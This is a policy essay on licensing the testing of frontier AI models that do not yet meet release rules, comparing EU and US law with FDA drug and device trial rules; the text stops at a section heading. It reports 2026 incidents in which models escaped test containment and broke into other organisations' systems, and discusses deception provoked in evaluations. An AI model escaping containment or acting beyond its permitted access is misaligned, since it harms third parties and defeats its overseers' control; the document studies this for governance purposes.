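# Licensing the Testing of AI Systems That Do Not Yet Meet Safety Rules

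## Why a ban on unsafe AI leaves a question about testing it

A test licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is official permission to test a named AI system, for a limited time and under stated conditions, when the system does not meet a rule required for release. Other fields have had such permissions for decades. A drug company may give an unapproved medicine to volunteers, and a carmaker may drive a prototype that breaks a safety standard, if an authority has approved the trial. As of December 2026, no general licence of this kind appears to be in force anywhere for the most capable AI models, but legislators have begun to draft the sort of rule that would make one necessary. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models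 it judged unsafe.

A release requirement is a safety rule that a system must meet before anyone may offer it to the public or customers. To find out whether a system meets the requirement, somebody has to run it and watch what it does. During the test, an unsafe system may do the damage the rule exists to prevent. So a legislator who bans the release of unsafe systems still has to decide who may run one, where, and on what terms.

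Companies' own rules already work this way. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below a set danger threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The company cannot establish either condition without testing the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators could respond to a poor result by requiring further tests, more safeguards around the model, or more training on different data. Under each of these remedies, the developer keeps running a model that has just failed.

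In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Representative Greg Casar then called for regular mandatory safety testing, while Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what the risks were if developers had no other way to set up such tests. The Washington Examiner reported both reactions in *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). They are hard to reconcile unless someone controls how the tests are run.

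### Frontier models, containment and internal deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so bills tend to use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026 that is not law, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A rival bill to ban superintelligence uses 10²⁵ for the "advanced" systems it would pause, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One advantage of counting operations is that a developer can know the total without running the model. But release requirements are mostly about how the model behaves, and a developer has to run it to find that out.

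Containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep a test from affecting anything outside it. For example, running the test on a network with no route to the internet is a technical limit, and requiring two people to approve any change to that network is an organisational one. Containment can make a test less useful, because a model that has no opportunity to misbehave gives little evidence of how it would behave if it had the opportunity.

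Internal deployment is a developer's use of an unreleased model for its own work, as distinct from testing the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a system that performs tasks and generates value, but only inside the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A company might test a model in the morning and use it to write software that afternoon, on the same servers. One reasonable way to tell testing from use is to ask whether the company relies on the output. If engineers put the model's code into their products, they are using the model, even if they also log its mistakes and call the project an evaluation.

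### Exempt the tests, forbid them or license them

A law can deal with the testing of non-compliant systems in three ways.

A ban can exempt all testing by applying only when a system leaves the developer's hands. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme. It defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover in-house tests. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" is narrower and excludes even third-party access if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. EU law also has a research exemption, though its scope is disputed.

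The case for exemption is mostly practical. Developers find faults by testing, and if they must wait for a permit, they find them later. Developers of frontier models run large numbers of tests during and after training, and an office that had to approve each one would either delay them all or approve applications without reading them. Capacity is a problem even for release decisions, which are far fewer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that requires an evaluation before release, and warned that the requirement would be effective only in proportion to the evaluating agency's capacity. Requiring a permit also gives developers a reason to test less if they fear what an application would reveal.

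However, exempting AI systems from safety rules until release assumes that harm starts only when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper say this assumption comes from ordinary product regulation, and they think it fails for AI systems that do high-stakes work before any customer sees them. A government could still have emergency powers over exempt systems. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development as well as deployment if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But officials can use such a power only if they know about the risk, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to learn which unreleased systems exist or what they can do.

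The opposite approach is to ban the tests along with the system. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, found bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The most detailed is the American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sanders argued that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before there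 is another warning shot. In its strongest form, the argument is that if a system can defeat any containment its developer can build, testing it is about as dangerous as releasing it, and a failure would be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from it.

That argument seems sound for the systems it describes, but those systems can be hard to identify. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to have the listed capabilities, and a regulator cannot tell whether a given model is one of them without examining it. The bill would also have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. To confirm that a capability is gone, someone must try to bring it out again, which means testing a system that may not comply. The prohibition on advanced models short of superintelligence would last only until the agency had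 written its rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the bill appeared, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

Licensing lies between these. The developer applies, and an authority reviews the particular test and approves it, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models AI regulation on the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power, which make companies demonstrate safety before they market or operate a product. It adds that research on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is itself a source of danger. Licensing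 is attractive for testing because oversight begins early. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, in the phases when the risks are least well understood. A licensing authority could permit a test in a well-isolated facility and refuse the same test in a poorly isolated one. It would also learn of near misses that an exempt developer could keep to itself.

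Licensing causes delay, requires a lot of scarce expertise, and may make a test that should not happen look respectable. A licence also protects people only to the extent that its conditions are sound and the authority can check that they are met. A legislator would probably combine the three answers, leaving harmless tests alone, licensing those that could do serious damage outside the laboratory, and perhaps forbidding a few. The authority would then not have to approve every test, but the results would depend heavily on where the law draws the lines between these categories.

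### What a licence is not

People use "licence", "waiver" and "exemption" loosely, but each permits a developer to do different things. A waiver lifts the release requirement for a particular product, so the holder may offer it to customers even though it fails the rule. A test licence keeps the requirement in place and allows the holder only to run the test. When the licence expires, the system still cannot be released unless the results show that it now passes. A permanent exemption takes a whole class of activity outside the rule, with no application or expiry date and usually no official review of individual cases.

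Voluntary evaluation is easier to confuse with a licence. A developer lets an outsider examine its model, but the outsider has no legal power to permit or prevent anything. In practice, the distinction can become unclear. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 at the US government's request and began with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Axios then reported on July 8 that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank regards this as formalising government approval, and puts the word "voluntarily" in quotation marks. It may well be right about the effect, but a request and a green light are a poor substitute for a permit whose terms other developers can read and a court can review. The exchange also concerned a release, whereas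 a test licence would cover testing before release.

A test licence needs an authority that can refuse a test beforehand and stop it once it has begun. An evaluation can be compulsory without giving anyone that power. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for staying out of the federal programme, but the U.S. Senate text sets no pass mark. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the evaluator cannot block deployment, and the developer may release the system if the evaluator misses its deadline.

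### Known failures, unmeasured systems and removed safeguards

Systems fall short of a release requirement for different reasons, and an application that does not say which reason applies is difficult to judge.

Sometimes earlier tests have shown the developer that the system fails in a specific way, and a new test checks whether a repair works. The natural design is to give the model the same tasks before and after the repair and compare the results. Because the developer knows the fault, it can design the containment around it, for example by focusing mainly on the network if the model tends to break into other computers.

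In other cases nobody can yet measure whether the system passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of deployment decisions to uncertainty about a model's effects after release. One proposed remedy is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but the paper leaves open whether that approach suits a technology that changes so fast. Testing a system that nobody can yet measure is partly a test of the measuring method. It makes sense for a regulator to start with narrow permissions and widen them as results arrive, because the developer does not know how large the hazard is. The regulator should also not treat "no failure found" as a pass when the method is new.

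Developers also remove the safeguards from some systems on purpose. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, meaning versions built to comply with any request. Testers want these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, and only a version that does not refuse will show whether it is. Even if the version intended for customers meets every requirement, somebody could steal the helpful-only copy or use it for ordinary work, so the most important licence conditions cover who holds that copy and when they must delete it. Bad behaviour during such a test also differs from an accident. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke.

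One project can involve all of these. For example, after repairing a model, the developer knows that the old version failed but does not know whether the new one passes until there are enough test results.

### An invented case

The case that follows is hypothetical. The rule, the developer and the numbers are all invented, and serve to make the later choices concrete.

A law allows the release of a frontier model only if the model takes a seriously harmful unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. For example, a model asked to fix a customer's software might break into another company's servers to get what it needs. Such an action counts against the model even if containment prevents any harm during the test, because it would have been harmful outside the test. The developer's current model takes such an action in 1 in 500 tasks, so the developer may not release it. Its engineers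 have devised a repair that they believe removes the fault, and they want permission to run the repaired model on realistic tasks alongside the old version for comparison. They may also ask to switch off the outer safeguards for some runs, to see whether the repair changed what the model attempts or whether the safeguards are just blocking the same attempts.

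## Which tests current law reaches, and where a licence requirement could begin

The developer in the invented case could probably run its comparison today in the European Union or the United States without asking a regulator for permission. Other duties might still apply. In the EU, they depend on how one reads an exemption for research. In the US, they come from state law and from arrangements that companies join voluntarily.

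### The EU exemption for research and testing

The European Union's AI Act leaves most testing outside its scope. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law, such as data-protection rules, still applies to this work. According to Recital 25, one of its explanatory passages, the Act aims to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The recital also applies the exemption to product-oriented research, so it covers companies preparing a model for sale as well as universities.

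The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of such testing covers temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Articles 57 to 61 contain permit rules for these trials. The exception for real-world testing is a poor fit for a model that escapes a test and reaches other people's computers, because the developer did not choose to test it there and presumably did not intend it to break into other companies.

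A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places the heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this class. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

It is harder to say when these duties start. A company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the EU market. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities, and the provider should assess risks continuously from then on. The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass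 the threshold. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate the total before the run begins. Officials may therefore hear about a frontier model long before its release. The notice mainly gives the estimated computing power and explains how the company calculated it, and the company does not need approval to continue.

One possible reading that reconciles these rules is that only companies that place a model on the market owe the duties, but the duties cover the model's lifecycle. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe would then have to assess it during testing, and a developer that never releases the model would owe nothing under these provisions. However, the Commission counts everything that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, so an experimental version might carry the same duties as another version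 already on sale. No court has ruled on this question. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The dispute over the 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the legal arguments Euronews collected.

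Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that an agent's escape counts as the developer putting it into service. A Commission official, who spoke anonymously, conceded that "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the breach at Hugging Face affected the EU market because it affected customers there. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

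The Commission has also argued more broadly that providers' obligations run from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement, as it told Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

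Which argument prevails matters for the design of a test licence. If the Act applies only after a system escapes and has effects in Europe, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, cannot act under it until containment has failed. If the Act covers risk assessment during research, the Office could question a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong.

Scannell's argument about Article 2(8) itself seems the better one. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither in the ordinary sense. Article 2(8) does not mention effects on the market. The lifecycle argument is stronger, at least for a model the developer goes on to sell. It is weaker for a model that stays in the laboratory, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it never placed on the market,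 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The answer could depend on whether that model came from the same pre-training run as one OpenAI has released. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models.

The Commission has taken the view that at least one duty under the Act can apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. If OpenAI had to file that report, an incident during testing was enough to create the duty.

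The inquiries are still at an early stage. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first round of requests to leading providers included a question about whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

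Even a clear win for the Commission would not give it a licensing power. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but these remedies do little about a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. Such limits would closely resemble licence conditions, but they would come after the first failure.

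### Unreleased models that are already at work

The exemption for testing barely addresses internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers much of it. The argument starts from the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". To get useful work out of a model, a company normally builds it into a larger system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a company that puts such a system into service also counts as having placed its model on the market. The model would then be subject to the Act's duties for general-purpose models even if no customer had used it.

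The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The European Commission counts internal use as market placement in the same two cases, provided the people whose rights are affected are in the Union. A company that relies on an unreleased model to run a chatbot it sells in Europe arguably meets that test, while one that has the model summarise staff meetings probably does not. Much internal coding work falls between these examples.

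A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. On Pistillo's narrow reading, the company must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else, so a general-purpose model that also helps with products would not qualify. The Act does not define "scientific", so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, an experiment counts as scientific research only if the laboratory uses less than one tonne of the substance a year under controlled conditions, meaning that it has procedures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not require tests to be contained in this way, but a legislator who wanted to keep an exemption for low-risk AI testing could add that condition.

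Pistillo concludes that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act, and that internal deployment falls inside it unless its sole purpose is scientific. If so, a company has a reason to keep calling its work "testing" for as long as it can. The period before release can be long. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company that uses a model only in its California offices may also not be using it "in the Union", although the Act has a separate rule for systems whose output is used in the Union.

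### The United States

American federal law does not require a licence to test a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. ArcaMax reported that President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A company that declines a review can carry on testing, and it does not have to tell anyone before it starts a dangerous test.

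California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly covers internal use, whereas the EU Act leaves its coverage open to interpretation. As Pistillo points out, the California law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. However, it does not require them to get permission before running a particular test.

The FRONTIER Act would extend duties of this kind nationally. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers' safety measures. The summary lists no licence for the tests themselves.

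Some of the bill's duties would nevertheless apply before release. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model internally. A verification organisation could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

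That emergency power would put the burden of proof on the Secretary, who would have to justify at a hearing any order to stop the developer, whereas a licence applicant has to show why the test should go ahead. The threshold is also very high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that broke into a few companies' servers would probably fall well short of that, so the power would not reach a test like the one in the invented case.

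The bill might even make a test licence harder to introduce. According to Trahan's office, any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A state would struggle to write a useful test licence without such conditions.

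Other proposals focus on release. The Senate negotiators' draft, as Stan described it in September, would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of deployment excludes in-house tests. The Sanders–Casar bill would require firms to submit plans to officials before development, but its final approval comes before public deployment. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up. Much of that research consists of experiments on advanced models, so a pause would need rules about which tests may continue.

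### Five possible triggers for a licence

No legislature has settled where a licence requirement for AI testing should begin. A law that requires test licences has to name the fact that makes one necessary, and vague wording could defeat the scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the term "critical safety incident". It notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

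Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a licence requirement based on compute alone would cover every very large model, even one that is only answering exam questions on an isolated machine, so applications for harmless tests would overwhelm the licensing authority. It would also miss a smaller model trained specifically to break into computers. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability.

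A developer could also avoid a compute trigger by building on another firm's model. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, the company could use about 3 × 10²⁵ more without becoming the provider. That is three times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. The FRONTIER Act would count the original training and later modifications together, which would close most of this gap. But the text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials raise the threshold and gives them no matching power to lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models will fall below the threshold each year.

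Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. A rule could require a licence once a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. But someone has to test the model to find out, so the first and least predictable tests would happen before the requirement applied. Abilities that nobody thought to measure would not trigger it. A developer could also delay the measurement, or test half-heartedly and report a low score.

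EU law has a partial remedy for this. Once a model passes the compute threshold, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to provide evidence that it does not. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission considers that evidence. The Commission also does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to stop classifying a model this way. A licensing law could similarly treat a large model as dangerous until the developer has measured it with the safeguards off.

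A trigger based on removed safeguards would catch the helpful-only copies that developers use for research. But it would miss a model fresh from pre-training, which never had safeguards, and a developer could avoid it by leaving one nominal filter in place. A better trigger would depend on whether the copy lacks any safeguard that the developer would rely on for release. The FRONTIER Act's existing concept of a "substantial modification" would not help here, because it refers to changes in how a developer deploys a model, and removing the safeguards from an in-house copy does not change deployment.

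Tests connected to outside systems are the most likely to hurt strangers, and an inspector can check much of the evidence of a connection in the network settings. But OpenAI's models reached the open internet by exploiting a flaw in an environment that was supposed to contain them. A licence requirement based on the connections a developer *intends* would have missed that test. The law could instead base the requirement on what the model could reach if any one barrier failed. That wording would also cover a developer that sends the model's traffic through a company server and calls the arrangement internal.

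The remaining option is to require a licence once people outside the company use the system. This would cover trials with volunteers and early previews for customers, where the people affected may know little about the system's faults. It would miss every in-house test, including those that led to the 2026 incidents. If the law also exempted evaluation by third parties, as the FRONTIER Act would, a company could easily avoid the requirement by describing a customer preview as an evaluation.

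### Sorting tests into no notice, notice and licence

Together, these triggers cover much of what each misses. Compute could determine which models go on an official register, with a separate power to add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. Every model on the register would count as dangerous until its developer had measured it. A test would need a licence if a dangerous or unmeasured model could affect outside systems or people, either directly or after a single barrier failed. A developer would also need a licence to give software tools to a copy that lacked its release safeguards.

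Some less exposed tests would require only notice. The developer would describe the test in advance and could start without waiting for an answer, unless the authority imposed a hold, an order barring the test until the developer resolves a stated problem. Notice would suit a first text-only measurement of a dangerous ability, or a trial in which outsiders use a model whose known faults are minor. All other tests could go ahead without a licence or notice.

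All five models in the table are unreleased, and none has yet met every release requirement.

| Test | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large model answers mathematics problems on an isolated machine, with its safeguards on and no tools | No notice | Only its training compute stands out, and the model is already on the register |
| Staff measure for the first time how well a new model can plan a cyberattack; it answers in text and nobody runs its code | Notice | The ability is unknown, but the model cannot act on anything |
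| Twenty paid outside testers use a model that sometimes gives wrong tax advice; earlier tests found no serious hazard | Notice | The testers know about the fault, and the developer can cut off access |
| A helpful-only copy attacks a simulated company network | Licence | The model has tools and no safeguards, and its task is to break in |
| The developer in the invented case compares its old and repaired models on realistic software tasks | Licence | The old model has a known habit of harmful unauthorised action |

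The last case shows why a known fault matters. At its known rate of 1 in 500, the old model should take about ten seriously harmful actions in 5,000 tasks, and the containment has to work each time. Switching off the outer safeguards for some runs would further strengthen the argument for a licence.

It is harder to decide whether the text-only cyberattack test should require a licence. If the model is very good at the task, staff will have working attack plans that somebody could steal. A legislator who worried more about theft than about escape might reasonably require a licence for that test too. The requirement would delay testing when the developer knows least about its model and most needs to measure it.

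Developers would initially have to classify their own tests, and some would be tempted to split a risky project into pieces that each needed only notice. The authority could count related runs on the same model as one test unless the developer justified treating them separately. A single licence could then cover a series of similar runs, which would also spare the authority repetitive applications. The licence should not cover engineers' use of code from those runs in the company's own products.

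## How experimental drugs and devices are tested before approval

American law forbids companies to sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective. The law makes an exception for trials, which a company obtains by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). The IND is a closer model for a test licence than drug approval, which people who propose an "FDA for AI" tend to have in mind.

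The US rules for testing experimental drugs are in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR). While an investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect, the drug is exempt from the approval requirement, and the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) may ship it to investigators, who give it to the subjects. Tests on animals or in test tubes need no IND. A trial of a drug already on sale also needs no IND if the sponsor does not want to make new claims about the drug and the trial does not significantly raise the risk. The FDA does not accept applications for these exempt trials of marketed drugs, which leaves its reviewers more time for other applications.

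### What the sponsor files, and the 30-day wait

An investigational new drug application (IND) must give a reviewer enough information to judge whether the first people to take the drug will be reasonably safe. The sponsor describes what the drug contains and how it is made, and reports its effects in animals and laboratory tests. The sponsor must also identify the people who concluded from those results that a human trial was reasonably safe, report any earlier use in humans, and name any country that withdrew the drug for safety reasons.

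The most important document is the protocol, the plan for each study. It states who may and may not take part, roughly how many subjects the sponsor wants, how the sponsor will set the dose, the highest planned dose, and how the sponsor will watch for harm. For a first trial in humans, the protocol can outline most of the design but must detail the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests and monitoring of vital signs.

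Unless the FDA objects, the IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, or earlier if the agency allows it. The trial may therefore begin with only the FDA's tacit approval. Part 312 makes an exception for emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as patients who arrive at hospital unconscious. Those trials may not start without the FDA's written authorisation.

### Ethics boards, consent and the three phases

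Even if the FDA does not object, an institutional review board must approve each study and keep it under review. The board is an ethics committee, often based at the hospital or university running the trial. It must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution, and it can suspend a study it has approved. Investigators must tell subjects about the foreseeable risks and obtain their consent, and subjects may leave at any time.

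Drug trials usually go through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers and tests mainly for side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand people. In Phase 1, the FDA's review focuses on the subjects' safety. From Phase 2, the FDA also considers whether the study could produce data good enough for approval.

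This order limits how many people a dangerous drug can reach before anyone notices, but small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures 1 person in 500, a Phase 1 trial with 80 subjects would have about a 15% chance of producing even one injury. A Phase 3 trial with 3,000 people taking the drug would almost certainly produce at least one.

A sponsor must file an amendment before it raises the dose, lengthens exposure, adds many more subjects or drops a safety test. It can go ahead once it has sent the amendment to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it, with no new 30-day wait. The same applies to a new study under an existing IND. If a change removes an immediate hazard, the sponsor may make it at once and tell the FDA afterwards. After the initial 30-day wait, the FDA therefore controls the programme mainly through its power to intervene.

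### Safety reports and clinical holds

A sponsor must send the FDA an urgent report about an individual subject's illness only if the illness is serious, the investigator's brochure (the summary of known risks) does not list it, and some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. The sponsor must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a harm that the brochure does list.

| What the sponsor reports | To whom | Deadline |
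|---|---|---|
| An unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | FDA | 7 calendar days after the sponsor first receives the information |
| Another serious, unexpected suspected reaction, or signs of a significant new risk from animals or other studies | FDA and all investigators | 15 calendar days after the sponsor decides that the information qualifies |
| Further data that the FDA asks for about a report | FDA | 15 calendar days after the request |
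| Progress of each study, with all deaths and the subjects who dropped out after an adverse event | FDA | Within 60 days of each anniversary of the IND |

The first two deadlines start at different times. A sponsor must report a death that its drug may have caused within a week of learning of it. For less urgent cases, the 15 days begin only when the sponsor decides that the case qualifies, so a slow assessment delays the report, although the rules require sponsors to investigate safety information promptly. The rules let a sponsor file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

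The FDA can delay a study or suspend one already under way by imposing a clinical hold. In Phase 1, the main grounds are an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects, unqualified investigators, a misleading investigator brochure, or too little information to judge the risk. From Phase 2 on, the FDA can also impose a hold if the study's design clearly cannot meet its objectives. An official can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

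A hold can be partial. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the company MacroGenics paused enrolment and told the FDA after serious events in four patients, one of whom died from the treatment. The agency then barred new patients but let those already in the study keep taking the drug.

Under the eCFR text, a sponsor can start a new trial if the FDA does not respond, but cannot resume a halted trial without the agency's reply. Once the sponsor has answered every point in a hold, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays stopped even if the agency misses that deadline. The FDA can also terminate an IND, for instance because the sponsor made an untrue statement, failed to report, or ran a trial substantially different from the protocol. The sponsor normally gets 30 days to respond, but if there is an immediate and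 substantial danger, the FDA can terminate first and hold a hearing later.

### Limits on selling an unapproved drug

A company could profit greatly if the exemption let it start selling early. Part 312 forbids sponsors from promoting an experimental drug as safe or effective, distributing it commercially, or test-marketing it, though they may still publish scientific findings. Sponsors also may not unduly prolong a trial once the results seem sufficient to support an application for approval.

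A sponsor needs the FDA's written permission to charge subjects for an experimental drug. It must show that the drug might offer a significant advantage over existing products, that the trial's data are essential, and that the drug costs so much that the trial could not happen without payment. The sponsor may recover only direct costs, such as materials and shipping, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation. It may not recover research spending or the cost of factories built for later commercial production.

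Some patients receive experimental drugs as treatment outside the main trials, an arrangement called "expanded access". A sponsor that wants to charge for the drug must give reasonable assurance that charging will not interfere with its development. For the largest programmes, the sponsor must include evidence that enough people are joining the trials. Permission to charge lasts a year at most unless the FDA renews it. Without these conditions, sales could draw patients away from the research that justified the exemption, because a patient who can buy the drug has less reason to join a trial.

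### Device studies, sorted by risk

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to heart valves, and Part 812 of the same title divides studies of them by risk. A "significant risk" study involves a device that could seriously endanger a subject's health, safety or welfare, as many implants and life-supporting machines could. The sponsor needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. As with drugs, the study can begin after 30 days if the FDA has not objected.

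A device study without significant risk can begin once the ethics board approves it, without any filing with the FDA. The sponsor must still obtain consent, monitor the study, keep records and refrain from promoting the device. Some studies are exempt altogether, including many that use an approved device for its approved purpose.

The sponsor first classifies the risk of its own study and explains its reasoning to the ethics board. If the board disagrees and finds a significant risk, the sponsor must tell the FDA and apply for permission to run the study. The FDA makes the final decision. A developer that wrongly classified its AI test as low-risk would face no such check unless the law named someone to review the classification.

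Reporting also differs slightly for devices. Investigators have up to ten working days to tell the sponsor and the ethics board about an unanticipated adverse device effect, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*. If the sponsor finds that the effect poses an unreasonable risk to subjects, it must end the studies that carry the risk within five working days of that finding.

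### How often the FDA objects, and the pressure to start sooner

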